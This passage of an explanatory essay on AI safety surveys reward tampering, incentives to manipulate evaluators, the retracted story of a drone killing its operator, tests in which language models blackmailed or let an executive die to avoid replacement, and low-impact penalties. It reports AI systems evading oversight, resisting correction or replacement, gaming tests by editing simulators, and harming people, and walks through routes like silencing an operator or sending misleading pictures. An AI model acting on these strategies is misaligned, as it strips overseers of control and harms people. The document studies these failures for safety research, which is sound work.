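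Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a new video game 50 times and then moves on to another. To do well, it must use the first few attempts to work out what the score depends on, then pursue that. He doubts that any system could collect reward far better than people across many settings without trying to. He also thinks the dispute is partly about words. In his terms, saying that a chess program "just wants to win" means that it is convinced reward comes from winning, which brings the argument back to the third assumption.

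The video games show that some tasks require an agent to treat its score as evidence about its goal, but not that an agent would do so if it stopped learning before deployment and saw no rewards afterwards. Cohen expects such agents to be less useful for jobs that have to be learned on the spot. The argument now depends on this forecast about what people will want to build, which may be right.

Humans also look like a counterexample, because natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people make that their aim. Cohen replies that evolution works slowly and only through real-world trials, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training program with a good model of the world could simulate sperm banks in advance and select for agents that would use them.

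Other ways of breaking the assumptions are designs that Cohen recommends or has worked on himself:

- An agent that cares only about its next few rewards breaks the fourth assumption, because a test would use up much of the time it cares about. Its horizon has to be shorter than the time it would need to tamper with the clock that ends the episode.
- A sealed room breaks the fifth. The agent shares the room with an operator who asks questions and gives rewards, and the episode ends before the door opens, so the agent gains nothing from events outside. It could still talk the operator into rewarding false answers.
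- A pessimistic agent breaks the second. It judges every plan by the worst result that any reasonably plausible model predicts. For a plan as novel as taking over the world, some model will predict a disaster, so the agent stays with familiar actions.

Cohen thinks other AI systems would not protect people from an agent like this if those systems also fit the first four assumptions. The agent could offer to secure full reward for them too, and they would have no reason to refuse. Two equally strong agents could share a defence against comets using fewer resources than they would need to fight each other. His argument does not cover systems built in one of the ways just described.

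### When an agent gains from influencing its evaluators

In the box example nobody stands between the world and the reward, but in practice the signal often comes from a person. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a test for whether an agent could gain by influencing that person. It uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects and the agent's decision and its reward each have a place. Their example is a system that chooses posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. In simplified form the diagram is:

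posts → user's opinions → clicks

posts → clicks

Everitt and colleagues prove that the system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that thing, to its reward. The user's opinions lie on such a path. If emotional users click more predictably, for instance, the system may get more reward by showing posts that stir up strong feelings. Whether a path creates an incentive depends on how strong the effects are, which the arrows do not show.

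An evaluator who presses a reward button has the same place in the diagram as the user's opinions. The agent might do best by working well, by flattering or threatening the evaluator, or by getting rid of the evaluator and putting a weight on the button. Which is best depends on the actions available, as it did with the kitchen door, so a designer cannot tell from the diagram alone.

The researchers suggest rewarding the system for predicted clicks, using a separately trained model of what the user originally liked. This removes the arrow from the user's opinions to the reward. The posts may still change those opinions as a by-product, which the theorem does not rule out. The system no longer gains reward by driving the user away, but it no longer loses any either, because the model keeps predicting clicks for a user who has left.

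Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, use the same kind of diagram for agents that interfere with the reward process. They separate changing the program that calculates the reward from falsifying the information that goes into it. Covering the camera falsifies the information. For changes to the program they use a small grid in which an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

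R = θ_d × (diamonds in the area) + θ_r × (rocks in the area).

Each θ is either +1 or −1, and it flips when the agent steps on a particular square. The designers want diamonds to count +1 and rocks −1, but the agent starts with these values reversed. Visiting the user's square corrects them. With one diamond and two rocks on the grid, the intended behaviour earns at most 1 point per step. An ordinary agent earns 3 points per step by setting both values to +1 and collecting everything.

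"Current reward function" optimisation removes the agent's reason to change its reward settings. An ordinary agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state of the grid at time t and Θₜ is the settings at that time. When the redesigned agent chooses an action at time k, it adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ), so it judges every future state by the settings in force at the time of choosing. Under the starting settings, two rocks score 2. If the agent considers flipping θ_d and bringing in the diamond along with the rocks, it still uses the starting settings and scores the result as 2 − 1 = 1, so the flip is no longer worth making.

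The agent can still have an incentive to avoid correction. Suppose it foresees that visiting the user would change its settings and that it would then start collecting diamonds. This would score lower under its present settings, so it keeps away from the user. Everitt and colleagues also describe a version that plans as if its present settings will govern all its later choices. This agent ignores the effect of a correction, so it neither avoids the user nor steps on the squares that change the settings. They show that it has no incentive to influence its reward function if the function scores only the state of the world and does not itself affect that state. The second condition can fail when others can see the function, since the agent might then change it to look cooperative.

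This version doesn't prepare for a new objective, so it may push the diamond into a corner, where no correction will help. Changing how the agent uses its reward function also doesn't stop it from fooling the camera. If the current function is "the number the camera sees", the agent can still score 1 with a sheet of paper. Everitt and colleagues use separate designs to deal with false information.

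The researchers also consider agents that treat a person's feedback as evidence about a fixed, intended objective. Under similar conditions, such an agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative. That should give the agent a reason to keep the person alive, but the researchers warn that it might forcibly interrogate the person to learn more.

### Holding the unmentioned quantities fixed

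The box measured everything people care about, but designers of real systems will leave things out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation can then drive every omitted attribute to its minimum. As a remedy, they propose that the robot keep those attributes at their current levels.

Suppose a household has ten units of electricity, uses four for cleaning and four for heating, and values the result at the units for cleaning times the units for heating, or 4 × 4 = 16. A robot told to maximise cleaning first takes the two spare units, and the value rises to 6 × 4 = 24. It then takes units from heating, and the value falls to 8 × 2 = 16 and finally to 10 × 0 = 0. If the robot has to leave four units for heating, it can take only the spare units, and the value stays at 24.

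In general, when every unmentioned attribute stays the same, any change in people's welfare must come from the attributes in the objective, so a gain on the objective is a real gain as long as the objective values those attributes correctly. Keeping the other attributes fixed also rules out some improvements. Five units each would be worth 25, for example, but would require changing the heating.

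The designer only needs to know how to tell whether the heating has changed, not how much the family values it. For a whole household or a city, someone still has to decide which changes count and how to treat those that would have happened without the robot. Impact measures are attempts to turn this idea into a formula.

The theorem applies to people only when they are added to the model. If the number of people in a town is an omitted attribute, those people use resources that the robot could use, and the robot can reach a state with nobody left, then the theorem implies that the town ends up empty. The proof does not show whether any real system meets these conditions.

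### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a safe objective has to contain. In their setting, an outcome is a whole history of future observations, and the designer's true preferences, r*, give each outcome a score between −1 and 1. Nobody can write r* down in full, so the designer passes on some information about it and the agent works from a substitute, r̂. The designer has to do this before anyone knows which outcomes will be achievable. The agent then learns exactly how its environment works and chooses the policy with the highest expected r̂. The objective is consequentialist, meaning it scores outcomes, not the actions behind them.

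The paper defines a catastrophe by comparing two kinds of ignorance. An agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes is useless but fairly safe. For example, a robot with an untrained network falls over and stays there. The best average score for such an agent is V₀. A superintelligent agent that pursues an arbitrary objective is much worse, because it may rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise. Its best average score is V̄, with standard deviation σ̄. The paper assumes that V̄ and σ̄ are close to zero and that V₀ is well above V̄. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ and V₀.

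Their main theorem states that an agent can reach the threshold on average only if

I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1 / p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

The left-hand side is the number of bits the objective contains about the designer's preferences, and it cannot exceed the length of the designer's message. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probabilities differ. Here it grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one acceptable outcome from all possible outcomes.

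The factor 1/p reflects how attainable outcomes are. Each outcome has a probability that a capable agent aiming for it could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face, and p is the highest of these probabilities. In a simplified case, all outcomes are sorted at random into 1,000 groups, and only one group will turn out to be achievable. The designer does not know which, so the objective has to rank an acceptable outcome highest in every group. That takes about 1,000 times as much information as picking out a single acceptable outcome.

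Marklund and colleagues apply this to an agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes, which no designer could supply. These figures are illustrations, and the bound is very sensitive to them. If V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. Even with p at one in a billion, the requirement is 2.3 billion bits, or roughly 290 megabytes, which is a small dataset. For D to reach a terabyte, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be smaller than 1 divided by a number with trillions of digits. It might be that small if almost every conceivable history is worthless noise, but nobody has measured it.

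The theorem also assumes that the scores of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad gives no information about the next. A second version lets outcomes in the same known group share a score. The researchers argue that p could stay just as small, but they assume that the outcomes in a group are either all achievable or all out of reach. A broad group such as "the lights stay on" violates this assumption, because an agent could nearly always achieve some outcome in it but hardly ever a particular one. Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalisation to later work.

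In the power grid example, the agent earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, and it edits the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes create a serious risk of a large blackout. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but others would remain.

An outcome can count as a catastrophe here even if nobody dies. The theorem is about average scores on the designer's preferences, so it would cover a ruined electricity grid as well as the end of humanity. If the designer cares above all that people survive, a low average suggests that in many cases they don't, but that inference depends on the designer's preferences, not on the proof. The theorem also doesn't cover instructions about actions. "Do nothing" takes very few bits to specify, but a consequentialist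 objective can't express it.

The paper also has a more hopeful theorem about agents that optimise less strongly because they are penalised for moving away from the harmless, uninformed behaviour described earlier. However little information the designer can pass on, some objective and some strength of optimisation will do better than V₀, provided that some of the uninformed policies are really better than others. The theorem does not provide a way to find that strength. Marklund and colleagues also propose that people keep correcting the objective while the agent runs, which requires evaluators whom the agent has no incentive to manipulate or remove.

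## The story of the drone that attacks its operator

The best-known story of an AI system removing an overseer comes from a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator had the final say on each strike and sometimes told the drone not to attack. In Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*, Hamilton says the drone killed the operator because "it got its points by killing that threat". In his account, the trainers then took points away for killing the operator, and the drone destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

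No such simulation took place. On 2 June the Society added a note to its conference summary. In the note, Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton still defended the reasoning. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, quotes him as saying that the Air Force had never run the experiment, "nor would we need to" to see that the outcome was plausible. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no further details of the thought experiment's origin.

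The story spread for about a day before the correction. An article by Vice drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours, and Insider and Fox News ran similar headlines, according to Channel 4's *AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, ‘Kills’ Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test*. The source was a named officer in charge of testing AI, who said "we" and seemed to be reporting results. People working in AI had also been warning about its dangers. That same week, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had said the military should not have AI at all, according to the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*. Some retellings made the story sound even more real. One tweet, shared hundreds of times, told it in five sentences, and the word "simulation" appeared only in an attached screenshot.

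### Whether the attack would score highest

The story's argument is sound even though the report was false. Suppose a drone earns 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and the operator vetoes three of the ten sites. If the drone obeys, it earns 70 points. If it kills the operator before any veto arrives, it can destroy all ten sites and earn 100.

A penalty for killing the operator has to be at least 30 points to cancel this gain. With a penalty of 50, killing the operator earns only 50, so obeying is better. But the penalty doesn't apply to destroying the tower, which also stops the vetoes and still earns 100.

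Each extra veto adds 10 points to the penalty needed to protect the operator, so a penalty that protects a lenient operator may not protect a strict one. If the operator vetoes six sites instead of three, obeying earns 40 points and killing the operator earns 100 − 50 = 50.

Attacking the tower may use up missiles that the drone could have fired at the sites. If the drone carries ten missiles and uses one on the tower, it has nine left for the sites and earns 90, which is still more than the 70 it earns by obeying. If the tower takes four missiles, the drone earns only 60 and does better by obeying.

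Hamilton's account doesn't explain how a veto stops the drone from firing, and the arithmetic depends on it. If the drone could fire despite a veto and still collect the points, it would earn 100 without attacking anybody on its own side. So something must prevent it from firing at a vetoed site, such as a lock on the weapon that closes when the veto arrives.

The drone's plan also depends on silence counting as permission, so that only a "no" stops a strike. In Hamilton's telling, the operator says yes before a strike. If the weapon stays locked until that yes arrives, a drone that kills its operator at the start scores no points.

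### The nearest unblocked route

Suppose the designer also subtracts 50 points for destroying the tower. The drone can still earn about 100 points by flying behind a hill where the radio signal doesn't reach, damaging its own receiver, or firing before the operator has time to answer.

Arbital's *Low impact*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, calls this problem "nearest unblocked neighbor". When designers penalise the highest-scoring plan, the new best plan may be a similar one that the penalty doesn't cover. The drone's designer has to lower the score of every harmful plan that earns more than 70 points to below 70. If the designer misses even one, the drone will score higher by carrying it out than by obeying.

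A list of forbidden acts can work for a machine with few options. If the drone could only fire at missile sites, fire at the tower or return to base, a designer could quickly finish the list. The list is harder to write for a machine that can do more. Arbital also notes that such a list becomes more fragile if the system later gains the power to affect things its designers didn't have in mind when they wrote it.

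### Comparing the repairs

The table shows the drone's score for four plans under different scoring rules. It assumes that the weapon locks when a veto arrives, that the drone otherwise fires at every site, and that each attack has zero cost.

| Scoring rule | Obey | Kill the operator | Destroy the tower | Fly out of radio range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points per site | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
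| Also −50 for killing the operator | 70 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Also −50 for destroying the tower | 70 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| 10 points per site, but none after a veto arrives | 70 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 points only for sites the operator would approve | 70 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 10 points per site, −50 if the operator cannot veto | 70 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Withholding points after a veto arrives has no effect if the operator can't send one. The rule does help with a drone that has no lock on its weapon, since ignoring a veto would then earn 70 points instead of 100. But silencing the operator would still earn 100, so the rule gives this drone a new reason to attack the operator. The rule is easy to implement because the system only has to record the messages it receives.

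Scoring by what the operator would have said removes the gain from silencing the operator, but it leaves a tie, because the drone scores 70 whether or not it does so. The designer can break the tie by subtracting 10 points for each destroyed site that the operator would have vetoed. A drone that can't hear the operator and fires at all ten sites then scores 70 − 30 = 40, so the operator's answers are worth 30 points to it. The robot in the off-switch game keeps its switch working for much the same reason. But if the drone can predict every answer, it scores 70 with or without the operator, and a small advantage, such as not waiting for replies, could make silencing the operator the better plan again.

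This rule also requires knowing how the operator would have answered if asked. In a simulator, the designers can write down the three vetoes in advance, but in the field the score has to come from a model of the operator, and the drone gains points wherever that model wrongly predicts a yes.

Penalising the loss of the veto is the only rule in the table that scores obeying above all three attacks. It covers the hill and the broken receiver without naming them, because it applies to the result, whatever the method. The penalty has to exceed 10 points for each site the operator vetoes, so a penalty of 50 would fail if the operator vetoed six. The system also has to know at each moment whether the operator could stop it, which requires a working radio link, a conscious operator and a weapon that responds.

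The designer then has to decide whose actions count. If the drone loses points whenever the operator can't veto, it gains by keeping the operator from going to lunch. If it loses points only when it caused the loss, the designer needs a test for causation, and the drone can let an enemy missile hit the tower without giving a warning. Even when the veto works, the drone can still earn 100 points by sending misleading pictures, so that the operator sees nothing to object to. Other proposals rank access to an off switch above the task, or penalise the loss of people's abilities more generally.

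Engineers can also limit what the drone can do without changing how it is scored. Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering, told the BBC that aircraft designers include a second computer, programmed by older methods, which "can pull the plug" when the first does something strange. A weapon that stays locked until the operator approves a strike works on the same principle. Neither safeguard needs a model of the operator's wishes, but the drone must be unable to disable the second computer or forge the operator's approval.

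### What the drone would have to be capable of

To plan the attack, the drone has to represent the operator as the source of the vetoes, which a program that only picks out missile sites in photographs doesn't do. The drone also needs a way to interrupt the vetoes, and it has to plan far enough ahead to account for the points it could earn once they stop. Destroying the tower earns no points in itself, so a drone that chooses each shot for its immediate reward would never fire at it.

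Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws* points out that forces commonly disrupt an enemy's signals before bombing its air defences. A drone that had learned this tactic for its mission would only have to use it against its own side.

An agent could also find the plan by trial and error, without understanding what an operator is. But the programmers would first have to put the operator and the tower into the simulator as things a missile could hit, and make the vetoes stop when either was destroyed. In a simpler simulator, the operator might be a line of code that returns yes or no, which the drone could not attack. The BBC reported suggestions on social media that such an experiment, had it happened, would more likely have followed a planned scenario than involved a machine that learned as it went.

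The story's reasoning is therefore sound for a drone with these abilities and this scoring rule, but the story is not evidence that anyone has built one.

### Tests of models facing replacement

Researchers have run a related test, in which language models could harm someone who was about to replace them. Simon Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* summarises the study, which Anthropic published in June 2025 and which covered 16 models from several developers. The researchers placed the models in simulated companies and gave them control of an email account, according to TechTalks' *Anthropic research shows the insider threat of agentic misalignment* (2025). In one scenario, the emails implied that an engineer would soon replace the model and was having an affair, and models often responded with blackmail.

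In a more extreme scenario, the executive behind the replacement was trapped in a room that was running out of oxygen. The model could leave the emergency unreported and let the executive die. *I must delete the evidence* (2026), a later paper on AI agents that cover up crimes, says that models often did this, and that the original researchers called the scenario "highly improbable". The company, the emails and the executive were all fictional, and the researchers had built the situation to put the model under pressure.

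These models met the conditions of the drone story, since they could read about the person's role, had a way to act on it and could plan. But the scenarios had no score, so the models earned no points for staying in service. The results therefore show what the models did, not what would have earned the most reward.

Anthropic's later *Teaching Claude why* considers whether the company's own training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, which would have been closer to the drone's case. It concludes that the behaviour came largely from the earlier stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Later safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat, without tools such as an email account, and did too little to discourage the behaviour.

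In the blackmail test, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs, but Anthropic reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 never do. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason about ethics, repeated this scenario and another about corporate espionage with models from several developers. None of the 48 responses took the harmful action. *Narration-of-Thought* cautions that both scenarios are public and that a real test would need harder, less familiar ones. It did not repeat the scenario with the trapped executive.

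A model may also score well because it has recognised that it is being tested. Willison quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's published report on the model's behaviour and safety. Anthropic withheld the full results for scenarios involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for a crime, because the model often said that it was in a test. The company did not trust those results to show what the model would do in a real emergency.

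Training against a particular test has a weakness similar to the drone designer's list. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on invented scenarios resembling the blackmail test and almost stopped blackmailing people, but in situations far from those scenarios it misbehaved much more often than later models did. Anthropic had better results from training a model to give thoughtful advice to people facing ethical dilemmas, which improved its behaviour in tests that looked quite different. The resemblance to the drone is only partial, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have searched for a loophole, and what it learned may simply not have carried over to other situations.

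*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) returned to the subject with newer models from six developers. It acknowledges substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but reports that in other simulated jobs, models covertly changed code and helped users commit fraud. The researchers set out to find failures, so their results don't show how often models would do these things in ordinary use.

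The test closest to the drone story involves a simulated delivery robot with a gun. Kezin, hronir and Chua (2026), in *We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun*, told models only to deliver a package. When a protester blocked the warehouse entrance, GPT-5.6 shot the protester in 21 of 30 runs and then continued the delivery. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra never shot anyone. The protester had no authority over the robot, so this was not an attack on an overseer. The protester was also aggressive, which makes it hard to tell whether GPT-5.6 fired to finish the delivery or because it saw a threat.

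*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent Claude models on the same everyday situations, both in writing and in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in writing but were much less safe when they controlled the robot, often because they misunderstood their surroundings. One of them, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. A model that refuses to harm an executive in a story told through emails could therefore still be dangerous when controlling a drone, even if it has no incentive to remove its operator.

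## Low-impact AI: comparing the world with and without the machine

The drone's designer had to think of each harmful plan before attaching a penalty to it. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, written in 2015 and posted online in 2017, Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a penalty on change in general, which should also cover plans nobody has thought of. In their opening example, a machine could carry out the instruction "cure this person's cancer" by killing her and destroying every cell in her body. They hoped that if the machine had to leave the world much as it would have been without it, it would kill a few cancer cells and do nothing else drastic.

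### The penalty and the switch

The machine maximises

U = u − μR,

where u is its score on the task, R is a penalty for impact and μ is the penalty weight.

Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper limit on u but none on R. Without that limit, a big enough gain on the task could outweigh any amount of impact. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, an earlier blog post on the same idea, the score rises with each paperclip up to a thousand, then stays level. The limit should also be easy to get close to, so that drastic measures add little. Cohen's agent kept using energy to make full reward slightly more certain. If u runs from 0 to 1 and the agent is already 99.9 per cent sure of the maximum, it can gain at most 0.001 by going on, so even a small penalty would stop it.

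Measuring the machine's impact requires another world to compare with. Armstrong and Levinstein use the world in which the machine never turned on. The signal that starts the machine runs along a wire and through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. The machine starts if the signal gets through (X) and stays off if the gas blocks it (¬X). R measures how much the machine's forecast of the future given X differs from its forecast given ¬X. The designers can make ¬X as unlikely as they want, because a forecast that assumes ¬X does not depend on how likely ¬X was.

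Most later impact measures use a machine that is on but does nothing as their baseline. Lindner and colleagues point out that this differs slightly from a world without the machine, since its presence alone can affect its surroundings. Armstrong and Levinstein deal with this by putting the machine in a sealed room, which is meant to hide whether the machine is on rather than to contain it.

The penalty R compares forecasts because almost any act can have large effects by accident. Suppose a machine serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast on election day, the voter changes sides because of it, and that vote decides the election. Armstrong and Levinstein would still call the breakfast low impact, because nobody could have predicted the result.

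### Many coarse variables

No world with the machine on is identical to a world with it off, so one has to compare groups of similar worlds. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest choosing millions or billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. Worlds that agree on all of them form one cell. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any cell:

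R = max |P(cell | X) − P(cell | ¬X)|.

The variables on the list don't have to be ones anyone cares about. The brightness of the South Pole could be one. The hope is that a machine can't gain great power without disturbing some of them. The list has to leave out anything directly tied to whether the machine is on, such as its own electricity use.

A simple example uses two variables, whether the cancer patient is alive in a year and whether her city's electricity use is normal or high. Without the machine, she has a 20 per cent chance of recovering, and electricity use has a 90 per cent chance of being normal. The machine can do nothing, kill her, design a drug that works 90 per cent of the time, or take over the city's power supply to compute a drug that works 99 per cent of the time. The last two columns give U with μ = 0.5 for two versions of the task.

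| Plan | Alive, normal | Alive, high | Dead, normal | Dead, high | R | U if the task is "no cancer cells" | U if the task is "alive and free of cancer" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Kill her | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.91 | −0.09 |
| Design a drug | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Take over the power supply | 0 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

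The penalty prevents the machine from taking over the power supply, since the takeover scores below the ordinary drug. But if the task is only to get rid of cancer cells, killing the patient scores above the drug at every value of μ, because it has a higher task score and a lower penalty. The patient would probably have died without the machine, so her death is closer to the baseline than her recovery would be. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that this line of research uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge how well the machine has done.

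Dropping the patient from the list of variables doesn't help. Killing her and designing a drug would then both incur almost no penalty, and killing would still have the higher task score. If u is changed so that the task is "alive and free of cancer", the drug has the best overall score for any μ between about 0.26 and 1.11. In this example, the penalty protects the city from the cure, but the designer has to put the patient's survival into the task. A real murder would also cause an investigation and disturb other variables, though a miracle cure would attract attention too.

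The formula can also understate the machine's impact when there are many variables. Suppose a hundred of them are like independent coin tosses, so that each cell has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. If the machine fixes fifty of them, no cell's probability rises above 1 in 2⁵⁰, so R is less than one in a million billion even though the machine controls half the variables. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could also work. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, restates the measure using the largest gap on any single variable, which doesn't shrink in this way.

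### Importance and undetectability

Another version of R asks how much it matters to know that the machine was on. It uses a large set of utility functions, which are different ways of scoring the future, chosen to include roughly everything people might care about. It also uses a large set of other facts about the world. R is then

max |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|,

where E is the expected score, u′ is any of the utility functions and S is any selection of the facts. If a fishing village expects the same catch whether or not the machine was on, the machine has had no impact by the village's standard. This version ties the penalty to things people value, but it doesn't separate gains from losses. A cure that greatly improves the future by the patient's own standard has a high R.

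The remaining version treats impact as the traces a machine leaves behind. If no record of a nineteenth-century Londoner survives, that person probably had little effect on the world. The machine models an ideal reasoner who reads a random sample of all the data in the world fifty years from now. It estimates ρ, the smallest share of the data at which the reasoner's odds that the machine was on, or that it was off, would be expected to pass ten to one. If the machine had reshaped the world, a tiny sample would be enough. Armstrong and Levinstein set R equal to ρ, but ρ rises as the traces get fainter, so the penalty has to use something like 1 − ρ instead.

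A commenter on *Reduced impact AI*, an earlier post about this version, objected that a machine could run amok for 49 years and spend the fiftieth putting everything back. The reply was that it would have to recreate whole societies with false memories and catch up with light that had already left the solar system. One could also examine a stretch of years instead of a single moment. These answers make the plan very hard to carry out, but if the machine killed everyone and replaced them with perfect copies in time, the penalty R would still be zero.

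### Letting useful work through

A machine with very low impact can't do much good either. Lowering μ until the machine acts risks a sudden jump to unsafe behaviour, and Armstrong and Levinstein say there may be no safe setting at all. News that an AI had done anything might affect research, economic policy and philosophy, and then every visible act would have a large impact. Armstrong and Levinstein therefore look for ways to exempt particular effects.

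One way is to exempt a message. If the machine is off, a random process types something in its place, and R compares only worlds with the same message, O:

R = max |P(cell | X, O) − P(cell | ¬X, O)|.

The penalty no longer counts the effects of the message, but it still counts the effects of everything else the machine does. The message itself is therefore unrestricted and could be very dangerous.

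Designers can also limit the comparison to worlds with the same result. Suppose the machine recommends one of a thousand stocks, or, if the machine is off, a random process picks one, and people make an announcement if that stock beats all the others. R compares only the worlds with the announcement. A random pick would lead to the announcement one time in a thousand, so the machine has to leave the world looking as it would after a lucky guess.

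A third proposal divides the work between two machines, Alice and Bob. In its example, an asteroid is heading for Earth, and a laser can deflect it only if both of its aiming coordinates are right. Alice supplies the x-coordinate and Bob the y-coordinate, and each calculates its own impact assuming the other is off. If Bob is off, the laser will miss no matter which x-coordinate Alice gives, so by this calculation giving the correct one has almost no impact. The same is true for Bob, so both can give the correct coordinates and the laser deflects the asteroid.

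This stops working if Alice and Bob can move around and see each other, because their behaviour then becomes undefined. A follow-up post, *high impact from low impact continued*, describes what it calls a critical flaw: Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something else if Bob is on. Alice's penalty covers only worlds without Bob, so whatever the robot does in the real world, where Bob is on, is not penalised. The post tentatively suggests requiring that even a much smarter system could not tell from Alice's output that it mattered whether Bob was on or off. Nearly all of Alice's forecasts also end with the asteroid hitting the Earth, so harm that would appear only after that date hardly counts.

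Vanessa Kosoy raised a different doubt in a comment on Armstrong's 2017 announcement of the work, *Paper on reduced impact ideas*. A machine that only solves mathematical problems could do the job if people can describe the laser and the asteroid mathematically. If the machine has to work out the physics itself, a "correct" coordinate might influence the world in ways the machine's designers didn't intend.

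### Which part of the formula fails

Arbital lists what might happen if a very powerful machine had to cure cancer with as little impact as possible. Arbital's measure of impact, R, is the average distance between the outcome of the machine's plan and the outcome of doing nothing.

The machine might kill as many people as the cure saves. If the cure lowers a country's deaths from 500,000 a year to 400,000, and annual deaths are among the variables, R goes up. The machine can bring it down again by killing 100,000 other people. The cancer patients are still cured, so u stays the same. The flaw is that R counts the task's intended effect as impact. A longer list of variables would help, because that many killings would change other variables on it, but the machine would still have a reason to cancel the benefit in some less visible way.

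This is an example of offsetting, where a machine undoes the intended result of its task to get back to the baseline. Later researchers tested a baseline that restarts at every step, which removes the reason to offset. Lindner and colleagues argue that this goes too far, since a robot that opens the front door to go shopping ought to close it again. They suggest using a diagram of causes and effects to forbid the machine from interfering with anything that follows from reaching its goal. That requires a reliable diagram and a task with a definite end, and many tasks have no definite end.

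The penalty R could also lead the machine to alter its programmers. After a cure, they would celebrate, talk to reporters and plan new projects, none of which they would have done if the machine had done nothing. Any departure from that baseline adds to R, including people's own reactions to the cure. Arbital suggests that the machine might therefore make the programmers behave as they would have if it had done nothing, or spread across galaxies to keep everything else on its expected course.

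Arbital also mentions freezing the world in place, but this behavior better fits a baseline of the world's starting state. Naiff and Goel explain that a machine penalized for departures from that state has a reason to force everything back to it. The world without the machine would have kept changing, so a machine using that world as its baseline would have to steer events to match those changes rather than stop them.

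The limit on u gives some protection against these plans. One commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* predicted that the machine would use nanotechnology on a massive scale to hold the world to its baseline. Another replied that if u lies between 0 and 1 and doing nothing has no penalty, the machine will never choose a plan with μR above 1, because doing nothing would score higher. A takeover is then worthwhile only if R wrongly measures it as a small change. This argument fails if doing nothing also has a large penalty.

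That can happen in a chaotic system such as the weather, where tiny differences grow into large ones. If every act, even switching a transistor, eventually rearranges the whole atmosphere, every plan may get the maximum R. Subtracting the same penalty from every plan's score doesn't change their ranking, so the machine behaves as if it had no penalty and has no added reason to avoid causing a hurricane on purpose. If doing nothing is the only plan that avoids the maximum R, the machine does nothing unless μ is very small. Arbital warns that either problem could appear late. A weak machine with a simple picture of the world might behave well in training, then discover that everything it does affects everything else.

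This happens because of how R measures distance. Suppose a storm has a 50 per cent chance of happening whether or not the machine acts, but acting reshuffles the weather completely. The outcomes with and without the machine will then differ half the time, so the average distance between them is 0.5. But the probability of a storm is 0.5 in both cases, so the difference in probability is zero. Arbital's formula uses the average distance, as does Naiff and Goel's example, while Armstrong and Levinstein's coarse-variable measure compares probabilities. Lindner and colleagues also recommended comparing probabilities, but in 2021 they knew of nobody who had built an impact penalty that way.

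Arbital raises the concern that counting only foreseeable effects would let a machine release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. If the poison will kill ten people in a city of a million, each person's risk rises by only one in 100,000, but the forecast of total deaths rises by ten. Whether R registers the poison therefore depends on whether total deaths are on the list and whether ten more would stand out from normal variation.

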